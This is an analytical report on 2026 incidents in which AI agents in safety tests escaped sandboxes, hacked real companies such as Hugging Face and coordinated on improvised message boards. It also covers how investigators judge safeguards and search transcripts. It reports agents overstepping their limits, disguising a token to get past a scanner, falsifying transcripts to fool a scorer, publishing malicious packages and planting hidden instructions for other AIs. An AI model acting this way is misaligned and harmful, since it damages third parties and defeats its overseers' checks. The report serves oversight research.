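# Using unexpected AI behaviour in safety tests to assess monitoring and oversight

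## How an unexpected action tests the safeguards around a model

In AI safety testing, an anomaly is an action by an AI agent that its testers neither requested nor expected and that the task does not allow. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. During tests in 2026, agents left the environments that should have contained them, broke into real companies' systems and, in one case, exchanged messages with other agents they should not have been able to reach.

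When an AI agent steps out of bounds during a safety test, it also gives the safeguards around it an unplanned test, though most discussion of these episodes is about why the model did it and whether it would do it again. A safeguard is any layer that should prevent, detect or stop unwanted actions, including network limits, monitors and the people who respond to alarms. Investigators can review an episode afterwards to check whether each layer worked. Their findings are valuable because nobody staged the test, but it is easy to read too much into them.

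### Agents under test

A capability evaluation measures the most a model can do. In cybersecurity, it is often a capture-the-flag task, a hacking exercise in which the model must find a hidden string, called the flag, on a practice system. Because the task involves breaking into systems, the model works inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep its actions from affecting other systems.

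Sandboxes are rarely completely sealed, because an agent without tools cannot do much. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its own sandbox in a technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sandbox gave agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software packages, while separate controls governed the network. The strictness of these controls depended on what each run needed. Some runs had no internet access, while others allowed limited browsing or package downloads, which are possible ways out of the sandbox.

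The transcript of a run records the instructions, the agent's tool calls, their outputs and any visible reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Investigators rely heavily on this reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluation group's study of the Hugging Face case, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. But the reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that models often did not reason about their cheating in the chain of thought. Some did consider whether an action would count as cheating, and went ahead anyway. The written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of why an agent acted than the commands are of what it did.

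A live monitor reviews actions during a run and can block them or pause the run. An offline monitor reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. Either may be an AI model. For example, OpenAI's coding product Codex has a mode in which another model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions, then blocks a risky one or asks the user. What counts as success depends on when the monitor reviews the action, since an offline monitor that flags a break-in an hour later has worked as intended even though it didn't prevent the break-in. It also depends on how much the monitor looks at. In long runs, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that checks one action at a time will tend to miss such a sequence.

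### Why testers switch safeguards off

Models sold to the public have extra protections, including classifiers (automated filters that screen for dangerous activity) and standing instructions to the model. Capability evaluations often deliberately omit these, because a filter that blocked every hacking step would prevent a test from measuring the model's hacking skill. In its disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) explained that it leaves out the production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, does the same, but its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

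The safeguards left on vary from test to test. The Claude models in those three incidents kept their safety training but ran without classifiers or misuse monitoring. The OpenAI models ran without the cyber safeguards used in deployment, the production instructions or the automatic review of tool calls.

An incident that occurs when a product's safeguards are not running reveals little about the product customers use. Both companies maintain that their shipped safeguards would have blocked or flagged the behaviour. OpenAI cites its own preliminary experiments, run after the incident, in which agents' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems could drop below one per cent of the baseline when they ran with the Codex software and instructions. The companies may well be right, but the incident is not evidence either way, because the safeguards had no chance to work or fail.

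The incident bears directly on how a developer contains its own strongest models. OpenAI acknowledges that research workloads often lack production safeguards, and the model that mainly drove the July break-in was a prototype the company never planned to release. A model like that runs in the research environment and has no product version with better protection.

### Four outcomes for a safeguard

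When a model acts unexpectedly in a test, each safeguard that could have detected or stopped the action either worked, failed, had been disabled by the testers, or was missing. A hypothetical case shows how much these outcomes differ as evidence about monitoring and oversight.

Suppose a laboratory gives an agent a capture-the-flag task on a Friday evening. The practice machine holding the flag never started, so the task can't be solved. The agent finds a password in a leftover file and uses it to log in to one of the laboratory's file servers, which isn't part of the exercise. From there it tries to reach a public website, perhaps to look for a published answer. On Monday an engineer reads the logs and works out what happened.

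| Layer | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network rule between the sandbox and the laboratory's own machines | An out-of-date entry left the file server reachable | Failed |
| Live monitor on the agent's commands | Testers had disabled it to measure full capability | Switched off |
| Outer firewall | It blocked the connection to the website and logged an alert | Held |
| Person on call for weekend alerts | Nobody had arranged one | Did not exist |

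The broken network rule is the most certain finding, because a single counterexample disproves the laboratory's belief that no agent could get from the sandbox to the file server. The engineer can fix the rule that afternoon without knowing why the agent acted as it did.

The firewall's success supports a much weaker conclusion. It stopped one attempt of one kind, and a firewall that let through half of all such attempts would have had a 50 per cent chance of doing the same. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one attempt in twenty gets through, the laboratory would need about 59 blocked attempts in a row (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). Those attempts would also have to be independent, which they are not if the agent keeps retrying the same trick.

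An unexpected action also tests safeguards more when the agent tries harder to get past them. AISI reports a demanding real case, again involving a misconfigured task with no solution. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt triggered a security alert and did no damage, so prevention and detection both worked against a persistent agent. AISI still strengthened its systems afterwards.

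The laboratory has learned nothing about the live monitor. It can later run the monitor over the transcript to see whether an alarm would have sounded, but this method, called monitor replay, is a new experiment with its own assumptions.

The missing weekend responder is probably the finding the laboratory was least likely to reach any other way, since nobody tests a safeguard that doesn't exist. It also makes the firewall's performance less impressive, because the alert went unread for two days. Detection delay, the time between the first unwanted action and the first alarm that leads to a response, lasted from Friday night to Monday. The incident did not test anything behind the firewall, because the agent never got that far.

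Adding safeguards helps only if they fail for different reasons. If four independent safeguards each miss one unwanted action in ten, together they miss one in 10,000. The laboratory had two in force that weekend, the network rule and the firewall, which on the same assumption would together miss one in 100. If both relied on the same password, so that whatever defeated the rule also defeated the firewall, they would miss one in ten. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July, concluding that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another.

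In real episodes, it can be harder to classify whether a safeguard failed or was absent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two ways Claude reached the live internet. In Anthropic's own three incidents, the network limit failed because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In a separate AISI test, the model had internet access by design, so there was no limit to fail. A case in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* falls somewhere between. The security firm Xbow forgot to switch on its guardrails for a lab test, and its agent broke into a system and stole credentials. The episode is not evidence against the guardrails, since they were off. But checking that they are on is also a safeguard, and that check either failed or had never existed.

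### Planned attacks and near misses

The usual way to test safeguards is red-teaming, in which people, or AI models working for them, deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. A red team can repeat an attack, change one thing at a time, target a layer that no accident has reached, and count its attempts. An anomaly allows none of this, but it reveals a failure without anyone having to think of it first.

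Anthropic conceded in a later assessment of its incidents that its pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, the situation its models had faced. OpenAI's existing evaluations had also missed unwanted behaviour in a long-running model in limited internal use. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored access under monitoring. Developers can thus turn unexpected behaviour into a planned test, but only after it has happened once. Automated red-teaming may narrow this gap in testing because AI attackers can try far more routes than a person would list, though someone still has to choose which guarantees the attackers should try to break.

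Older industries study near misses, events that could have ended badly but did not. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organisations that deploy AI to treat near misses as data about the health of the whole system, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries for the same purpose. Some of the 2026 episodes were worse than near misses because outside companies suffered break-ins.

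Nuclear power is the closest match because its analysts reason about layers of safeguards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a programme on accident precursors since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Sattison (2004) explains the method in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*. Analysts draw an event tree that starts from a disturbance, such as the loss of the water system that carries heat away, and branches on whether each safety function works or fails. For a real event, they enter the failures that occurred, use estimated failure probabilities for the remaining branches, and calculate how likely the event was to damage the reactor core. In the first study, covering 1969 to 1979, they identified 169 precursors in about 19,400 reports.

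NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* also covers degraded conditions, in which equipment was unavailable or impaired without any initiating event. It treats a degraded condition as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least one in a million.

Both ideas apply to the invented laboratory. With the network rule broken, the monitor off and nobody on call, the chance that the agent would reach the website was the chance that the firewall would fail. That chance is a better measure of how close the laboratory came to harm than the fact that no harm followed. The network rule was also a degraded condition from the day it went out of date, whether or not an agent ever found the hole. But the laboratory can't estimate the chance of a firewall failure as nuclear analysts estimated failure probabilities, because they had records of past failures and of how often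 plants had needed each safety function, while the laboratory has only one blocked connection.

In aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics voluntarily send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs. According to the *Business Rules* of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, officials do not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes, and fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the database. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that NASA does not verify them. Such a collection is useful for learning what can go wrong but is a poor measure of how often it does. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes The New York Times as reporting that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade, and that it was unclear whether safety had worsened or reporting had increased.

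### Where the comparison breaks

Counts of AI anomalies are an even poorer guide to trends in risk than counts of nuclear incidents. US nuclear plants must report incidents by law, with inspectors permanently on site, and Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Even so, the selection criteria and risk models changed so much over the years that Sattison thought it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the reports. AI developers have to search their own transcripts, and what they find depends on how they search. Anthropic first found three incidents, then a fourth, older than the others, in transcripts that its first scan had missed. AISI presents its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Public incident databases do not fill the gap, because reporting to them is voluntary and, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, they usually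 lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought.

Models also change between incidents, far faster than reactors do. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, so they can't give a failure rate for any one model. Anthropic noticed that only the newest of the first three models stopped when it realised its target was real, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

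An agent with an unsolvable task may try one route after another and find a gap in the safeguards that random faults, such as a pump failure in a nuclear plant, would seldom hit. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) also warns that penalising detected misbehaviour in training can select for concealed misbehaviour, so a fall in recorded episodes need not mean that a model is behaving better. The nuclear comparison is a sound reason to examine single episodes layer by layer, but it gives hardly any support for drawing conclusions from trends in their number.

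### Early history

Reward hacking, which means getting a passing score in a way the task's designers did not intend, is much older than the 2026 incidents. The standard early example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. An agent that OpenAI trained on the game found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, later explained that the points for targets had changed which strategy was best. By mid-2025 evaluators had reported cheating in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time. AISI lists behaviours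 that others had documented, including hard-coding answers to programming tasks, searching online for existing solutions and trying to hack evaluation infrastructure to find the scoring function. The CoastRunners agent stayed within its game and so did not test any safeguards, whereas an agent that tries to reach the scoring system must first get past whatever protects it.

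## What happened in the main incidents of 2026

Most of the 2026 incidents became public between OpenAI's disclosures on 20 and 21 July and Google's on 18 September. Several had happened much earlier. The oldest took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The cases range from one agent posting its results on the wrong website to hundreds of agents attacking a company together.

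### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI designed one of its internal models to work on a problem by itself for very long periods. In May the company announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use and later paused it, and has described two episodes from that use.

One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to vary the learning rate, which controls how much a network changes at each step, and its results improved significantly. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the model instead followed the speedrun's own instructions, which are to submit results through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox blocked outside connections, but according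 to OpenAI, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same point.

The harm was slight but hard to undo. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model that another company was testing on the speedrun.

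In the other episode, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. It tried to fetch those solutions from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and told the user that it was trying to get past the scanner.

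### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must capture a flag by turning a particular software flaw into a working attack. The agent is instructed to use only that flaw. Many of the tasks appear impossible under that restriction. In OpenAI's own tests, there are 198 that no model has ever solved, and the benchmark's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible.

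From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, many with budgets large enough to run for days. Each had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to work in isolation from one another. The production safeguards were off. METR estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research prototype and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. All the agents could install software through an internal package service that the sandboxes shared.

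Agents had misused this service before. During a training run in May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found the note and added their own. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service, and on 4 July their heavy traffic brought it down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. OpenAI also blocked the routes it knew the agents had used.

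The messages resumed within about a day of the restart. One agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same package service, and posted a request for help where they would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents on this message board had worked out how to calculate the flags without carrying out the attacks. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for ways to fool it. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their runs but might help the rest understand the scorer. Some learned to falsify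 parts of their transcripts.

Agents first reached the public internet on 8 July, through the package service. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the machines hosting their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from going online directly, but it then reached the internet by exploiting further flaws in the package service.

The agents suspected that Hugging Face held material related to their tasks. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that caused Hugging Face's servers to return internal files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them ran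 its own code on a Hugging Face server. About 700 agents took part in all, including more than 90 per cent of those then active on the board.

The agents then ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. Less than 13 hours after taking control of a single server process, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They took production credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a live product. Most of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

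Other organisations suffered smaller intrusions. The agents stored stolen credentials and attack files in a customer's account at a hosting company that OpenAI does not name. They also took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open without a login, and relayed their traffic through it. Modal confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw to take control of the machine running their sandbox, then moved on to connected systems. In a separate run that day, agents using a different unreleased model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators of the package service again. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and opened connections that could have exposed some internal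 systems to the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

OpenAI states that the incident did not affect customer data and that the attacks on its own infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of what happened on 19 July.

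### The German wiki

In September another improvised message board came to light, this time on a public website. OpenAI's agents had been doing timed tasks that required them to retrieve information from the web. The test environment was meant to let them read web pages but not edit them. From May onwards, agents found they could edit DSEWiki, an obscure German-language programming wiki, and began leaving one another messages there. They exchanged answers, discussed technical problems and shared ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that the messages included tips for cheating on the tasks OpenAI was using to assess them.

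The known harm was to the wiki and its administrator, who began deleting the pages while the agents kept posting. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* gives two counts of the activity. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits, while the researchers who investigated the case suspected agents of making about 17,000 on DSEWiki and found roughly 1,000 more posts on other sites. The researchers had to infer who was responsible from clues such as account names, although OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents used the wiki.

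### Anthropic's four incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular, an outside partner that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection was misconfigured and open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag. The production safeguards were off in every case.

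The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found no sign that any of the agents tried to coordinate with others.

Claude Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company. It reached the real internet on about the 30th of its roughly 1,880 actions, using credentials it had found in the exercise. It then read a document suggesting that someone at the company would install a certain software package from PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. No package of that name existed, so the agent decided to publish a malicious one.

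The agent spent most of the run getting a PyPI account. It needed an email address, so it looked for a phone number to register one. It could not find a free number or get money to pay for one, although it tried online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

The agent published three versions of the package, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour after publication. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. During this check, one firm's scanner leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter that firm's live database. The session timed out while the agent was preparing another malicious package.

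Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find the name of one of its users. It attacked the intended target for most of the session without finding the user's name. Then it came across a real company with a nearly identical name to the fictional one, and attacked the real company's application instead, which was reachable on the internet.

In the most aggressive run, which was also the one Anthropic studied most closely, the agent downloaded every user's email address, read private data, retrieved chat histories and deleted a user account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded. The agent made the same mistake about the same company in four runs. Across those runs, it extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. In July Anthropic judged this the most serious impact of the three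 incidents it had found by then.

The third case involved an internal research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. Its assigned target shut down while the model was still working on it, because the test environment kept each target running for only 24 hours. The model went looking for the missing target and ended up on the public internet. It tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica.

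The agent then scanned about 9,000 possible targets. The machines near its old target belonged to unrelated organisations, but the agent took them to be exercises set up for other contestants. It broke in using passwords and access tokens, downloaded files and installed a script that let it control a machine remotely. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack.

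An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the January incident. It made the target machine in its exercise unreachable by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that it could no longer finish and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

In between, the agent explored its surroundings and got into an outside organisation's machine, where it found a password in a file and used it to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the agent used up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

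### Other developers using the same test environments

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which an agent helps a malicious employee get into a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had invented a name for the company, unaware that it matched a real but little-known web domain. The instructions gave the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in nearly all runs the models kept to those addresses. In a handful, models from different developers targeted the real domain. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

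This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident well. It doesn't account for all of Anthropic's cases, since Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of the first three and another challenge for the fourth. The four cases have the open internet connection in common. If the explanation is right, some of the developers' separate disclosures concern the same victim, so adding them together would overstate the number of companies attacked.

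OpenAI, one of the other customers, learned from Irregular on 29 July that one of its models had broken into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. As in Anthropic's cases, the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error that left internet access open. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the hacked company's internal systems.

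In August, The Record asked Irregular whether any other clients had had the same problem, and the company declined to give details (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google turned out to be another affected client.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May, guessing passwords in one case and using credentials from a public repository in the other two, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google confirmed the incident on 18 September and says Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real.

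### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's main incident took place between 25 and 28 July, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find protected data. It made 122 runs with seven models. Unlike Irregular's customers, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.

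AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By these figures, agents overstepped in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. Most of the 19 actions were not independent, because they were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

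That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code, and tried to plant hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

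The agents cooperated more loosely than those on OpenAI's message board. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these.

AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. A maintainer refused to approve the malicious code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it, but in an isolated environment. The Record reported that Mythos 5 had "planted malicious code in a real software project", whereas AISI described only a proposal that was rejected.

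None of the agents in the July incident tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems. In AISI's earlier case, the agent with the unsolvable task did attack the tester's systems, using code it ran on an outside service. The attack leaked no information, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

### Test conditions compared

The table covers the eight incidents with the fullest public accounts. No single condition holds in all of them.

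| Incident | Was internet access intended? | Were safeguards off? | Could the agent solve the task? | Did agents cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model, in the speedrun | No | No, OpenAI was monitoring its use | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Yes | Not always; no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Yes, about 1,200 agents |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No | Yes | Unclear; the malicious package may have been an intended route | No |
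| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | Yes | Unclear; the agent found no flag on the intended target | No |
| Anthropic's internal research model | No | Yes | Only until the target shut down | No |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Yes | Only until the agent cut off its own target | No |
| AISI, July | Yes | Yes | Yes, but some prompts led agents to think otherwise | Yes, some reused others' accounts and files |
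| AISI, earlier case | Probably, as was standard in its cyber tests | Probably, for the same reason | No | No |

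## Finding anomalous runs among millions of transcripts

Anthropic found all four of its incidents by searching old transcripts. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by the next day had found three, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Until the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

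Investigators cannot read every transcript, because a developer may hold hundreds of millions of them and a single incident run could last more than 30 hours. They first filter the transcripts with software, then review those that remain themselves.

### How a search works

In a typical search, investigators define the behaviour, filter the transcripts with a method that uses little compute, have an AI model review the rest, and check the hits by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by AISI researchers, describes a fuller version of this procedure.

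A search needs a definition of misbehaviour that names something visible in a transcript, because "Did the agent misbehave?" is too vague. The definition also determines what the search will miss. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a reviewer needs the agent's full instructions to judge whether it cheated. Even the full instructions might not have been enough in Anthropic's four incidents, because the prompts set no limits and a reviewer searching only for broken rules could have judged every run acceptable.

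Researchers often filter transcripts quickly by searching for words or patterns. Dubois and colleagues searched capture-the-flag transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find runs in which the model had refused to do the task. They found a few cases, but when they read transcripts they discovered that models also refused in many other words. For rare behaviour, they suggest filtering on a broader condition that nearly always accompanies it. For example, a search for agents that cheat by looking things up on the web can start with every run that used the internet.

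A model reviewer handles varied wording better, but it can lose track of material in the middle of a long transcript and sometimes reports things that are not there. Dubois and colleagues recommend splitting long transcripts into pieces and making the reviewer cite the passage behind each claim. But splitting can hide a sequence that looks wrong only as a whole.

Deleting incomplete runs before the search is also routine, but it calls for more caution here than in ordinary research, because runs that end abnormally are a likely place to find anomalies. At least two of Anthropic's incident runs ended that way.

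CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers in the early rounds and cut the false positives later. People then check what remains. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI is part of, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warned that its tool might have missed others. People can also reject real cases. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have.

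### Anthropic's searches

For its July search, Anthropic selected 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. It wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an agentic search, in which AI agents choose what to look up and read. The search found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

The July search also missed a set of transcripts from runs that had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, scanned them, and found the January incident. This suggests that the July search never examined the January run, rather than examining it and judging it harmless. If so, a more perceptive reviewer would not have caught the incident either.

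Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic on 2 September that it had not fully answered his questions about which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident about a week later.

After finding it, the company widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial filter selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9 per cent, that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses or the public IP addresses that identify machines on the internet. Claude then reviewed these. The scan found the four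 known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

If each of the seven incident runs counts as one transcript, the filter raised their share from about one in 69 million transcripts to one in 1.3 million. It also removed about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed, and it could have missed some incidents among them. A request routed through an internal package service, as in the Hugging Face case, might show only an internal address, and an agent that attacked its developer's own systems might not use the internet at all. The result is therefore reassuring about attacks on outsiders over a visible internet connection, but much less reassuring about anything else.

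The standard check on discarded transcripts is to read a random sample, but this gives investigators very little information about rare events. If they read 10,000 discarded transcripts and found no incidents, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about three in 10,000, but there could still be some 140,000 incidents among all the discarded transcripts. To be equally confident that there were fewer than ten, they would have to read about a quarter of the discarded transcripts, or more than 120 million.

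### Runs outside the search

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models, but reviews only part of the traffic. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, one monitor covers 25 per cent of potentially consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which models use tools. After further filtering, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers.

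The effect of a 0.2 per cent sampling rate depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or individual calls to the model. If it samples runs, the chance of picking at least one of seven incident runs is about 1.4 per cent. If it samples calls, the chance of picking at least one from a run as long as the Mythos 5 one, with about 1,880 actions, is 98 per cent. The reviewer would then see about four of the 1,880 calls and would have to recognise the problem from those.

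Some runs are not logged, so they cannot be sampled. In a case that rud.is recounts from the same report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents that were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. People discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

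### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Recall is the share of real cases that a search flags. Precision is the share of its flags that turn out to be real cases. A search with high recall can still have very low precision if the behaviour is very rare among all the runs searched (a low base rate).

Suppose one run in 100,000 contains a break-in, and a reviewer flags 99 per cent of break-ins and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless runs. In ten million runs, the reviewer would catch 99 of the 100 break-ins but also flag about 100,000 harmless runs. Only about one flag in a thousand would be real, a precision of about 0.1 per cent.

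The table applies the same arithmetic to the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. The error rates are assumptions, and every row is calculated as if the reviewer caught all seven incident runs.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 92 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 43% |

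At an error rate of one in 1,000, a person spending ten minutes on each flag would need about 1,500 hours to review them all. Anthropic's routine monitoring sends 50 cases a week to people, and at that rate the review would take three and a half years.

Making the reviewer stricter until the flags fit the staff available usually makes it miss more real cases. Kirgis and colleagues argue for accepting more false alarms when the aim is to find dangerous incidents. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare and a person can easily tell a real one from a false alarm, so the search should above all avoid misses. That is good advice provided that earlier steps have cut the flags to a number people can read. It suits database deletions better than cases that take some investigation to confirm, such as an agent attacking a company with nearly the same name as its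 fictional target.

### What finding four out of four proves

Anthropic's large scan found all four incidents the company already knew about, but four cases are too few to establish perfect recall. If the true recall were 47 per cent, the scan would have had about a 5 per cent chance of finding all four (0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05), so the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on recall is only about 47 per cent. Raising that bound to 90 per cent would require 29 known incidents with none missed.

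Even 47 per cent is generous, because the calculation assumes that the incidents were independent and that they tested the scan fairly. All four involved the same testing partner and the same kind of open connection, so a method that found one was likely to find the rest. Anthropic also knew about these cases of unexpected internet access when it designed the scan, which made filtering for signs of internet access an obvious choice.

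The scan found no new incidents, which is separate evidence, but its strength also depends on recall. With 47 per cent recall, a scan would miss a single unknown incident about half the time and all four of four unknown incidents about 8 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent recall, it would miss all four only 0.01 per cent of the time. The result makes many similar incidents unlikely, but it can't rule out one or two.

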